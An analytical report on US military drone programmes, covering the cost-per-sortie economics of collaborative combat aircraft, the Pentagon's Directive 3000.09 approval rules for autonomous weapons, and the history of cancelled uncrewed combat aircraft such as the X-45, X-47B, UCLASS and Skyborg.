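The comparison so far assigns no value to the pilot. Suppose the Air Force would pay an average of $20 million per lost fighter to avoid the harm to its pilot. Losing a fighter then costs $110 million, and the CCA breaks even at four times the fighter's loss rate. If the Air Force would pay $47.5 million, the CCA breaks even at five times the fighter's loss rate, so the two aircraft in the example cost the same per sortie. These averages include pilots who eject and get home, so the value of a life would have to be higher. If half the pilots survived unharmed, $47.5 million per lost fighter would mean $95 million per pilot killed or captured.

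Few governments would write down a figure like that, and the consequences they fear are hard to measure in money. A captured pilot gives the enemy a hostage, and a rescue attempt can lose more aircraft and crews. Commanders would also never send a crewed fighter on some missions. For those, the comparison with the fighter no longer matters, and the commander only has to decide whether the mission is worth an average of $1.375 million in lost drones.

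The Air Force mostly plans to send CCAs with fighters, which changes the calculation again. On a hypothetical dangerous mission, a fighter flying alone has a 3 per cent chance of being shot down, an expected loss of $2.7 million. Sending a CCA ahead of it cuts the fighter's risk to 1 per cent. The expected loss is then $0.9 million for the fighter and $1.375 million for the CCA, a total of $2.275 million. The drone therefore saves $425,000, not counting the value of protecting the pilot. A second CCA at the same risk would raise the total to $3.65 million, which would have to be justified by further protection for the pilot or by the extra missiles it carried.

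A low cost per sortie doesn't help much if lost aircraft can't be replaced, and the Air Force might have the money for replacements long before it could get the aircraft. If 150 CCAs each flew once a day and 5 per cent were lost each day, only about 73 would be left after two weeks. In that time, factories working at the pace needed for the first 150, about three a month, would replace only one or two of the 77 lost.

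### What it costs to stop a drone

The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other spends to stop it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Replicator's buyers wanted to force China to use interceptors that cost much more than the drones they destroyed. Hegseth complained in December 2025 that the United States faces the same problem, saying, "We cannot afford to shoot down cheap drones with $2 million missiles."

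If a defender fires one $2 million missile at each $35,000 LUCAS drone, it spends about $57 for every dollar the attacker spent. At that rate, stopping a raid by 100 drones, which cost $3.5 million in total, takes $200 million in missiles. The defender may also run out of missiles, which take much longer to build than the drones.

Firing the missile still makes sense if the drone would otherwise destroy a $100 million fighter parked on a runway. The defender can also look for a cheaper way to stop the drone, such as a gun or a small interceptor drone. If a $10,000 interceptor hits every time, the attacker spends $3.50 for every $1 the defender spends. The attacker's cost advantage can therefore disappear as soon as the defender changes its defences.

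Bryan Clark objected to Replicator in testimony that the Hudson Institute published in 2023. He argued that China, fighting close to home, could field targets more cheaply and in larger numbers than the United States could produce successful shots at them. If China sets out undefended $10,000 decoys, every $35,000 drone that hits one costs more than the decoy it destroys. American drones also need long range to reach the fighting, which makes them more expensive. Clark's point limits the case for large numbers of cheap drones but doesn't defeat it, because some targets, such as warships, are very hard for China to make cheaply.

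### How requirements raise the price

Aircraft usually become expensive gradually. Ten improvements that each add 7 per cent to the price will nearly double it, even if every one of them is worth having. Fendley told The War Zone that a company designing to a fixed cost should spend one more dollar if that would improve part of the performance by 20 per cent, and should also give up 2 per cent of some performance if that would save 20 per cent of an item's cost. Officials and engineers are often better at spotting the first kind of trade than the second.

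The F-35 is the usual example of an aircraft that became too costly and complicated. CSIS partly blames its "jack-of-all-trades" design philosophy and says a new generation of drones gave the Air Force a chance to do things differently. In 2023, Kendall worried that CCAs would end up "gold-plated".

Stealth is the hardest case for attritable aircraft because there is a good argument for it. Company sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Lockheed Martin's unsuccessful proposal for Increment 1 was more sophisticated and expensive than the Air Force wanted. An industry official argued to the same magazine that CCAs without stealth are "expensive cannon fodder" and that better air defences will soon make some stealth necessary.

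Under the loss formula, he would be right if stealth reduced the loss rate enough to offset its higher price. If it raises the price from $20 million to $30 million, the loss rate must fall by more than a third, for example from 6 per cent to under 4. But the same budget then buys a third fewer aircraft, and each one is harder to replace. An official looking only at the cost per sortie could approve the change and lose much of the mass the programme was meant to provide.

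This has not happened to Increment 2 so far. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kendall had described it as more advanced and expensive than Increment 1, but the Air Force reconsidered after wargames suggested that many simple CCAs would be more valuable in the Pacific. In April 2025 Major General Joseph Kunkel, who runs the service's force design and wargaming, expected the next aircraft to be closer to the "low-end". Defense One's *Next wave of Air Force drone wingmen could be cheaper, official says* (2025) adds that the F-47, a new crewed fighter, may reduce both the need for expensive drones and the money available for them.

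The Air Force has not yet committed to a design, however. In December 2025 it disclosed that nine companies were working on concepts ranging from affordable, attritable aircraft to "more exquisite designs", Breaking Defense reported. In July 2026, Helfrich said this stage would last about ten more months, after which up to six companies could begin early prototyping, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Air Force probably won't choose a design before mid-2027, so there is not yet one whose price could have grown.

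Some of the features under discussion could raise the price. Helfrich's example questions for the companies included whether an aircraft needs to operate without a runway and whether it needs to fly 2,000 miles. Either ability would be very useful in the Pacific, where China could bomb the runways.

General White has also said that finding more things CCAs can do in place of crewed aircraft "really changes the landscape of how we view cost". This is reasonable if a drone can replace a $100 million fighter on some missions. But the same reasoning leads to expensive requirements for a cheap aircraft, since almost any addition looks affordable next to an F-35. White says the programme's leaders set a cost figure early to prevent this and have stayed "well within" it. Keeping to that figure will be harder for Increment 2, because its purpose is still undecided.

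### Whether cheap machines encourage autonomy

The argument that cheap aircraft lead to autonomy rests partly on how little is lost when their software fails. If software crashes an uncrewed aircraft, no crew die, and if the aircraft cost $2,300, the developers can fly another the same afternoon. They can therefore test unfinished software earlier and learn from failures that would end a crewed programme. Even for CCAs, a General Atomics executive argued in 2023, companies could not go through an airworthiness panel every time they released a new algorithm.

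Labour costs are also a reason to automate. As drones get cheaper, their operators account for a larger share of the cost of using them, so software that lets one person supervise several drones may save more money than making the drones cheaper still.

A Small Wars Journal article argues that commanders and political leaders who expect to lose machines may become desensitised to losing them and come to favour quantity over "strategic discrimination". This could make them more willing to send drones on missions with poor information or unreliable links, where software would have to decide more. The article doesn't measure this risk. Desensitisation to losing machines seems plausible, but it wouldn't necessarily make commanders worry less about the people near the target.

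The strongest objection to the whole argument is that losing a drone and attacking the wrong target are separate kinds of failure. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones at $2,300 each. If software faults destroy 5 per cent of them on the way, the army loses 50 drones worth $115,000, which it can easily accept. If the software sends just 1 per cent to the wrong targets, that is ten attacks, possibly on civilians or the army's own soldiers. The drones' low price doesn't make those attacks more acceptable. It may even make the problem worse, because an army that can afford to launch ten times as many drones will make ten times as many of these mistakes at the same error rate.

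Low prices also limit the hardware available to the software. If a better camera and processor add $500, they account for more than a fifth of the budget for a $2,300 drone, but they would not noticeably change the price of a CCA. A cheap camera that shakes in the wind gives recognition software a poor picture, so the drones that armies can most easily afford to lose may be the least able to tell a tank from a tractor. This obstacle is likely to shrink, since processors are getting cheaper and software costs almost nothing to copy once written.

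In the American programmes, autonomy has not risen as prices have fallen. Soldiers steer many of the cheapest drones by hand, while software does almost all the flying on the CCA, which costs thousands of times more. This is partly because the CCA's makers can afford good sensors and years of testing. The CCA also has to work far from its operator, whereas a soldier can often steer a short-range drone all the way.

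Cheap drones increasingly have terminal guidance, which keeps the army from wasting drones that lose their radio link just short of the target. This guidance is cheap and worth buying because the soldier has already done the hardest part, choosing the target. A drone that had to choose its own target would need better sensors and far more testing, and a mistake could do much more harm than the loss of the drone.

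## US approval rules for autonomous weapons and their effect on the two programmes

American policy allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most offensive ones twice. An attack drone whose operator picks the target doesn't need that approval, but a CCA allowed to attack any hostile aircraft in an area would need it. Immature software probably limited Replicator's autonomy more than these rules did. The rules could matter more for CCA once its software can identify targets reliably.

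The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. Kathleen Hicks approved the updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), seven months before she launched Replicator.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2023 text in mid-August. Hegseth may have issued the update since then, and it could change any of the rules.

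### What "appropriate" human judgment means

Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. They don't have to approve each shot. The Service cites a 2018 government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons and between functions of the same weapon. An officer might meet the standard by sending a weapon to destroy any radar it finds in an area within the next hour, if the officer had good reason to expect only enemy radars there.

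The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get more input from an operator. This partly settles what a CCA should do if its link fails during an attack. Without a link, the aircraft can't get more input, so it would have to break off once it reached those limits. Until then it could continue the attack, and an operator could not recall it.

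### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve its development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve its fielding.

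The first review covers the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal opinion. The second covers the results of realistic tests, the operators' training, the final legal review and whether developers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it does something nobody intended.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended to be autonomous
- weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles, ships or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and an operator supervises them
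- similarly supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed drones, cyber weapons, mines, or munitions that an operator guides by hand. Replicator's two reconnaissance drones are unarmed in that role, so they don't need review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need", if one of the four reviewing officials asks.

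### An attack drone whose operator picks the target

A drone like the Switchblade 600 would go through the rules as follows:

1. The drone is armed, and software guides its final dive, so the directive applies.
2. The operator selects the target. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to home in on a target that a person has chosen.
3. The drone has no mode in which it is meant to choose a target itself, so it qualifies for the first exemption.
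4. It needs no senior review. It still needs ordinary testing, a legal review and trained operators, and officials should record why it is exempt.

The third step is the most likely to change. If the maker added a mode in which the drone, after losing its radio link, attacks any tank it recognises, the drone would need both senior reviews, even if soldiers hardly ever used that mode. Companies that want to sell the Pentagon drones that keep working when jammed will have to check whether the way they do this triggers the reviews.

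The word "intended" also gives officials considerable leeway, because a weapon can be technically able to do more than its users plan to allow. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If the military uses the Altius-600 that way, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, but a change of policy and some software might make it autonomous.

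### A CCA told to attack any hostile aircraft in an area

The second case starts in the same way and ends differently:

1. The CCA is armed and uses software to carry out attacks, so the directive applies.
2. The pilot has chosen an area and a kind of target, but not the targets. The directive treats a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific group, but not a general class of targets. "Any hostile aircraft" is a class, so the CCA would be selecting targets itself and would count as autonomous.
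3. The exemptions for defensive weapons don't fit a patrol that goes looking for aircraft to shoot down.
4. An earlier approval would cover the CCA only if it wasn't substantially different from what officials had approved, including in its algorithms, missions and targets.
5. Without such an approval or a waiver, the CCA needs both senior reviews.

Already being in production wouldn't exempt the FQ-42 and FQ-44, because adding such a mode would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. A regional commander couldn't approve the change alone, even temporarily. The Air Force could try the mode in an exercise before the second review, because the directive doesn't count exercises as fielding.

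Small changes to the order can lead to a different answer, as the table shows.

| Weapon and order | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier steers a drone by cable until impact | Outside the directive | No |
| A CCA attacks four particular aircraft the pilot has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A CCA shoots down missiles aimed at its pilot's F-22, and the pilot can stop it | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Probably not |
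| A CCA does the same after losing its link to the pilot | Autonomous, with nobody supervising | Yes, if officials intend it to have this mode |

In the second row, the directive lets software choose when to fire. The strictest reading of the Air Force's promise about who decides to fire would not allow this.

A specific group of targets may also break up before the weapons reach it. A Just Security article gives the hypothetical example of a swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may search for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original formation. The same problem could arise much faster with four fighter jets.

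### What the public and Congress can find out

The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot infer from its silence whether officials reviewed a given Replicator drone or CCA.

The named Replicator drones were probably exempt from senior review if operators choose their targets. The Air Force's description of CCAs as "semi-autonomous" suggests it is relying on the same exemption. Both are inferences from the rules. The classified long-range weapons and boats are harder to judge because the Pentagon hasn't described how they select targets.

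Congress is entitled to know more. According to the Congressional Research Service, three recent defence laws require the Pentagon to:

- tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it
- report to them each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons
- notify Congress of waivers.

According to ETO AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, the waiver notice is due within 30 days and must cover the reason for the waiver, the weapon and the waiver's duration. The Pentagon can put some of this in a classified annex.

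Many of the hardest judgements are about whether a weapon is autonomous at all, but the three laws, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, don't require the Pentagon to tell Congress why it classed a weapon as semi-autonomous. A CCA classed that way might never appear in an annual report, even if the decision was close.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also define "appropriate" human judgment more precisely. Operators would need ways to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. But the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of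 the technology, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds from the testing office that would have to check these weapons.

### Whether rules, technology or money limited autonomy

The evidence suggests that Replicator's autonomy was limited mainly by technology, not by the approval rules. Its drone boats were accident-prone, and waiving every review would not have made them ready to choose targets. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported early on that the programme might hasten decisions about autonomous weapons, but the software for large groups of drones wasn't advanced enough to make such a decision necessary.

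Replicator was also unusually well placed to get approval because of its access to the people who decide. Admiral Christopher Grady, who helped Hicks choose its systems, had a place in both senior reviews as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Hicks, as deputy secretary, could grant waivers. They might, however, have been reluctant to use those powers for their own programme.

Late budgets probably affected the number of drones more than what each one could do. The Pentagon was also late to start work on coordination software, and more money in 2025 would not have fixed that delay.

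Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy drone could detect and attack enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s. A radar is much easier to recognise than a tank among tractors because it transmits a signal. If none of Replicator's drones worked like the Harpy, the reason was more likely military need, policy or caution than a lack of technology.

No public test has yet shown that a CCA can reliably identify hostile aircraft, so officials would have little basis for approving a mode that depends on this ability. If the software improves, the approval review could become the main barrier to giving the aircraft broader permission to fire.

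### Whether the review is too strict or too weak

When the Pentagon released the 2023 version of its directive on autonomous weapons, an official told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. That is correct, but an approval procedure can still discourage development.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, called the senior review "incredibly rigorous". A programme manager with a two-year deadline has a reason to leave target selection to a person, since doing so avoids the review. A manager who wrongly believes the policy bans autonomous weapons might never propose one.

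This deterrent effect is plausible but hard to measure, since an idea that a manager drops seldom leaves a public record. The revision may also have reduced the effect. In Breaking Defense, experts said the new text made an "amorphous" process usable by adding a flow chart and a working group that can advise whether a weapon needs review. They saw no major new limits on what the Pentagon could develop.

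Human Rights Watch (2023) makes the opposite complaint and calls for transparent reviews, limited use of waivers, and binding national and international law. It also points out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. Its criticism and the deterrence argument can both be right, because the process may be slow enough to put off an ordinary programme manager while doing little to restrain a deputy secretary who wants a weapon quickly.

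The Pentagon may also fail to apply its own standards. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that congressional auditors surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The directive relies partly on the same body of policy, so this shortage could weaken reviews that look demanding on paper.

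### What the Pentagon wants to be free to do

The administration's 2026 policy favours speed. In January Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". The June memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations, though it also calls for AI that is reliable and controllable. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) presents the memorandum as part of a shift towards caution. The text gives some support to both readings, and the updated directive will better show which one prevails.

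The memorandum is clearer about who should control military AI. It requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. These rules followed a dispute in February between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, partly over the use of its Claude model in fully autonomous weapons.

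The Pentagon evidently wants to decide on such uses without a supplier's veto, but that doesn't show it has decided to field such weapons. Officials have long kept the option open and, according to the Congressional Research Service, have said that rivals' choices might compel the United States to develop them.

### Planning software falls outside the rules

The directive expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. A $2,300 drone that chose which tank to attack would need both senior reviews, while a planning program such as Thunderforge would probably need neither, even if its recommendations influenced an entire campaign.

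CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should close this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring more decisions under review, but it might still not cover software that only advises a general on which region to attack first.

The Senate committee's bill would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so software could still help choose the targets from which a president selects.

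## Earlier US uncrewed combat aircraft that were cancelled or given other roles

The Pentagon has been trying to field an uncrewed combat jet since the late 1990s. None of the seven programmes described here had put an aircraft into service by December 2026, although most did well in tests. Those that ended or changed roles did so mainly because of money and disagreements about what the aircraft were for. A simple formula gives an estimated success rate of about 11 per cent for such programmes, but it depends heavily on which programmes are counted.

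### The X-45 and the joint programme

In 1999 the Navy and DARPA began work on an uncrewed combat aircraft for carriers. The Air Force and DARPA had a separate project, which produced Boeing's X-45. In 2003 the defence secretary's office made the services combine the two projects as the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme (J-UCAS). According to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015), the aircraft were to attack air defences, jam radars and strike targets in "deep, denied enemy territory".

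The Department of Defense's *Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems (J-UCAS)* reports that by 2004 one of Boeing's two X-45A prototypes had dropped an inert satellite-guided bomb from its internal bay, and the pair had flown in formation. CCAs first flew in formation some 22 years later. The Air Force Test Center's *X-45A Joint Unmanned Combat Aerial System Performed Weapons Release Test* describes another test, in which the two X-45As worked as a team against simulated threats. After the first strike, a disguised threat appeared and the second X-45A destroyed it.

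Funding for J-UCAS was already shrinking by then. The programme lost more than $1 billion in early 2004, according to *Innovation Lost*, a study Turner and Wickert wrote at the National Defense University in 2015–16. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* reports that the defense secretary's office blamed "many competing needs" and told auditors it was still committed to the programme. The office ended J-UCAS in 2006, about six years before the services had planned to decide whether to develop an operational aircraft.

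The Pentagon's 2006 defence review had recommended this, with the Air Force working on a new bomber and the Navy developing its own carrier drone. In the same review, the Pentagon expected about 45 per cent of the future long-range strike force to be uncrewed, Weatherington told an industry audience that July (*Unmanned Combat Air Systems*, 2006). Officials evidently still favoured uncrewed strike aircraft, but the Air Force no longer had a programme to build the X-45. Both X-45As went to museums. Boeing's larger X-45C had no future after the Navy chose Northrop Grumman's X-47B over it in August 2007, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*.

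### The X-47B

The X-47B had the narrower purpose of showing that an uncrewed jet could operate from an aircraft carrier. It first flew in 2011 and first landed on a carrier in July 2013. The Navy spent more than $1.4 billion on the demonstration.

The Navy received approval to plan UCLASS, the successor to the X-47B, in 2011, while the X-47B demonstration was still under way. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, got this order wrong when it wrote in POGO (2018) that the Pentagon killed the X-47B in 2016 for lack of money and that the Navy then began UCLASS. The X-47B was also never meant to enter service, so "killed" is a little strong for a demonstrator that had done most of what the Navy asked of it. Congress did keep authorising money for it after the Navy said it wanted no more, because some members hoped it would lead to a proper combat aircraft.

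### How UCLASS became a tanker

The Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS) program was supposed to produce a combat aircraft, but over five years the Pentagon reduced it to a tanker.

| Date | Main job | Airspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, as the Navy's follow-on to J-UCAS | Surveillance, strike and attacks on air defences | High-threat |
| June 2011 | Surveillance and precision strike | Highly contested |
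| December 2012 | Surveillance, with a light strike capability | Mostly uncontested |
| February 2016 | Refuelling other aircraft, with some surveillance | Outside enemy air defences |

The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior military body that approves what new weapons must do, made the 2012 change. Turner and Wickert report that it cut the weapons load from roughly 6,000 pounds to 1,000. Affordability became the top priority. The Navy had to be able to buy enough aircraft to watch one area 600 nautical miles away continuously for no more than $150 million. If that took two aircraft, each could cost up to $75 million. Turner and Wickert note that crewed jets with comparable stealth cost substantially more.

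The Navy said it could start with the simpler aircraft and improve it later. Critics doubted this because some design choices are very hard to reverse. The Navy wanted the drone to fly for at least 14 hours without refuelling. Robert Martinage, a former under secretary of the Navy, argued that this required giving up survivability, weapons and room for future equipment. A later upgrade could add a better sensor but could hardly turn an airframe built for endurance into a stealthy bomber.

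Congress sided with the critics. Randy Forbes, who chaired the House subcommittee on sea power, and Senator John McCain wanted an aircraft that could get through Chinese air defences. For 2016, Congress more than doubled the Navy's budget request and told it to develop "penetrating, air-refuelable" aircraft. By then the argument had delayed the main development contract by about three years. GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2016) adds that four companies had already prepared designs for the surveillance version, and that switching to a strike aircraft would probably have meant revisiting those designs.

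In February 2016 the Pentagon dropped UCLASS from its budget request and proposed the tanker that became the MQ-25 Stingray.

### Resistance in the Navy, or a shortage of money and tankers

Hicks saw part of this from inside the Pentagon, and Sherman wrote the budget testimony that announced the tanker. They say it was "generally accepted" that UCLASS had met cultural resistance, and they quote Turner and Wickert for the argument. But their account is much more cautious than one that blames the Navy's pilots. They concede that the decisions may have been the wisest course and mention reports that the Joint Staff had pressed the Navy to lower its requirements.

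Turner and Wickert conclude by elimination that organisational resistance kept the Navy from adopting UCLASS. They write that new technology fails to catch on because it doesn't work, because nobody has arranged the move from research to purchase, or because the organisation resists it. They rule out the first two causes because the X-47B had shown that the technology worked, and UCLASS had an approved requirement and support in Congress. They also see resistance in the fact that the Navy accepted an uncrewed aircraft that would help its fighters but not one that might replace them.

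The argument has two weaknesses. The X-47B showed that a drone could take off from a carrier, land and refuel, but not that the Navy could build an armed, stealthy version at an acceptable price. Turner and Wickert also do not list cost as a separate explanation, though their paper describes a price cap that such an aircraft would struggle to meet. Both were from the Air Force and were writing about another service's choice within months of it.

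Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who made the final decision, gave Aerospace America a different account. He said one group wanted an expensive stealthy bomber, the White House wanted a long-range drone for hunting terrorists, and the Navy wanted an aircraft to watch the area around its carriers. Work asked what the carriers needed most, and officials agreed on stealth. He then asked whether a new drone could provide it sooner than buying more F-35Cs, the carrier version of the stealth fighter. They said it couldn't, so he sped up purchases of the fighter and chose an uncrewed aircraft he thought the Navy could afford.

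Work is defending his own decision, but he had supported uncrewed aircraft in a report he co-wrote in 2007. An unnamed defence official gave much the same reasons at the time in Breaking Defense's *Good-Bye, UCLASS; Hello, Unmanned Tanker, More F-35Cs In 2017 Budget* (2016). The Navy was short of fighters, and it was using some of its Super Hornets to refuel the others. Even Forbes said after the announcement that cost constraints ruled out the investment for now.

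The budget figures support part of this explanation. U.S. Navy budget documents from early 2015 show planned spending of about $2.4 billion on UCLASS development from 2017 to 2020. The tanker plan for the same four years came to about $1.6 billion, roughly a third less. But UCLASS by then was already the cheaper surveillance version. Lack of money therefore explains fairly well why the Pentagon did not pay for a stealthy bomber, but less well why it replaced a surveillance drone with a tanker. The shortage of tankers explains that switch.

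A rough calculation shows how much a tanker could help. Aerospace America gives the Super Hornet a combat radius of about 930 kilometres and China's DF-21D anti-ship missile a range of 1,850. A carrier that stays out of the missile's reach therefore can't send fighters to the Chinese coast without refuelling them. The Navy wants the MQ-25 to deliver fuel about 926 kilometres from the ship. Ignoring reserves and fuel burned in combat:

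1. A Super Hornet that fills its tanks at that point can fly another 1,860 kilometres.
2. It needs 926 of those to get home from the refuelling point, which leaves 934 for flying further out and back, or 467 each way.
3. Its radius is now 926 + 467, or about 1,390 kilometres.
4. If a second tanker meets it on the way back, it can go a full 930 kilometres beyond the first, for a radius of about 1,860.

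One tanker adds about half to the fighter's reach, and two extend it just past the missile's range. The X-47B's range of 3,890 kilometres implies a radius of up to 1,945 kilometres without a tanker. Range was therefore a reasonable argument for a strike drone, but the tanker's supporters could reply that refuelling would help hundreds of fighters the Navy already owned.

The evidence for cultural resistance is weaker but shouldn't be dismissed. Congress offered more money for a strike drone and the Pentagon still chose the tanker, which looks like reluctance. But the 2016 request was only about $135 million, so doubling it for one year did little to pay for the next decade of spending. Culture may have mattered earlier, through the assumption that crewed fighters had first claim on a tight budget. A Hoover Institution chapter on military budgets supports a version of this, suggesting that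 specialists who face replacement by a new technology may fight it through budgets, doctrine and personnel choices, though rivalry between specialties can weaken or strengthen this resistance.

The Navy's aviators did not object to drones in general. Turner and Wickert report that Rear Admiral Michael Manazir, the Navy's director of air warfare, was already imagining one F-35 pilot in charge of three drone wingmen, which is close to the plan for CCA. If pilots welcome drones that work for them rather than replace them, CCA should meet less opposition than UCLASS did.

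The Air Force's earlier experience also suggests that a program can survive resistance from service leaders. Robert Gates, as defense secretary, could not understand why the Air Force's leaders were so reluctant to treat the Predator and Reaper drones as an enduring part of the force. He kept pressing them during two wars, and the Air Force bought the drones in large numbers. UCLASS never had a sponsor as determined as Gates, and it was never needed for a war.

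### The MQ-25 today

The tanker project has been slow and expensive. In 2016 Manazir expected uncrewed aircraft on carriers in the early 2020s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Navy Can't Be Afraid to Fail*. The Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026) reports that the first development aircraft flew in April 2026 and that the Pentagon now expects an initial capability in 2029, four years later than first planned. The report attributes the delay to production problems, schedule changes and a workers' strike. The Navy awarded Boeing the first production contract, worth $562 million, on 14 September, according to Giangreco's *US Navy, Boeing ink first MQ-25A Stingray production contract* (2026).

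The Pentagon estimates the whole programme at $19.4 billion for 76 aircraft, or about $256 million each. That figure includes development, so it isn't comparable with the $75 million each that UCLASS's price cap implied. Even a simple tanker will have taken about 13 years from the decision to build it, so it is hard to believe that the Navy could have had a stealthy strike drone soon after 2016.

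Part of UCLASS survives as equipment on carriers. The Navy kept working on control stations and carrier modifications while officials argued about the aircraft. It installed its first full control station on a carrier in 2024, and later drones could use the same equipment. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, describes the MQ-25 as a dedicated tanker with a secondary surveillance role, and says it will also help develop the technology for future uncrewed aircraft. Robert Work similarly hoped that a cheap start would let the Navy move to uncrewed combat aircraft "when and if the time was right".

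### Skyborg and the Valkyrie

Skyborg was an Air Force project to develop software that could fly cheap drones alongside crewed aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory promised "full-mission autonomy" and a system that would adapt and decide at machine speed. The software first flew in 2021 on a Kratos drone in Florida, and the Air Force then used it on another company's aircraft.

Dale White, the general who now oversees CCA, said this showed that the software could move between completely different aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Wildly Successful’ Skyborg Will Become Program of Record*. That ability is much less than full-mission autonomy, and the demonstrations did not show that the software could fight. By late 2022 the Air Force was winding Skyborg down and passing its work to CCA. It never fielded Skyborg as such, but it kept the program's most important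 idea, to buy the autonomy separately from the aircraft.

The XQ-58A Valkyrie, a cheap jet made by Kratos, was one of the aircraft on which the Air Force tried out such software, and it has outlasted the projects it began in. It made four experimental flights with F-35s, starting in 2024, and in January 2026 the Marine Corps chose it as the basis for its first drone wingman. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the $231.5 million agreement funds an initial 24 months of development, with Northrop Grumman supplying the mission equipment and autonomy software.

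In April 2026 a Valkyrie flew an electronic-warfare test with several F-35s and an F/A-18. A Marine operator controlled it from beyond the line of sight, and it returned to its recovery point autonomously, according to a Kratos press release in Seapower's *USMC Valkyrie Demonstrates Beyond-Line-Of-Sight C2 in Flight at Test Range* (2026). Kratos expected to finish the first prototype for the Marines that summer and says it is working towards producing about 40 Valkyries a year for all its customers.

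The Valkyrie's low price has probably helped it survive. It costs $6 million to $8 million without certain mission systems, according to *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each* (Trevithick, 2026). An aircraft at that price can replace a lost customer more easily than a stealthy bomber can. But the Marines don't expect their first Valkyries until 2029, and in a message from early 2026 the U.S. Marine Corps still referred to a "future program of record", meaning an established programme with its own place in the budget.

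### Gremlins and LongShot

DARPA's Gremlins project aimed to launch groups of small drones from a large aircraft to scout or jam radars from close range, then catch them in flight. DARPA wanted to recover four within half an hour. In October 2021 a C-130 transport caught one X-61A drone in the air, which demonstrated the hardest part of the idea on a small scale. No service has publicly adopted the system.

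In 2021, DARPA began developing LongShot, a drone that a fighter or bomber would launch and that would fire its own air-to-air missiles. The launching aircraft could stay further from the enemy, much as with a CCA. LongShot remains a research project, and no service has announced plans to buy it.

### A base rate for uncrewed combat aircraft

A base rate is how often comparable past programmes reached a given outcome. The table shows each programme's status as of December 2026. "Not yet" means that the programme could still reach the outcome.

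| Programme | Fielded at all | Fielded in the combat role planned | Fielded with the autonomy planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-45 and J-UCAS | No | No | No |
| X-47B | No | No | No |
| UCLASS, now the MQ-25 | Not yet | No | No |
| Skyborg | No | No | No |
| XQ-58A Valkyrie | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| Gremlins | No | No | No |
| LongShot | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| *Predator, for comparison* | Yes | No | – |
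| *Reaper, for comparison* | Yes | Yes | – |

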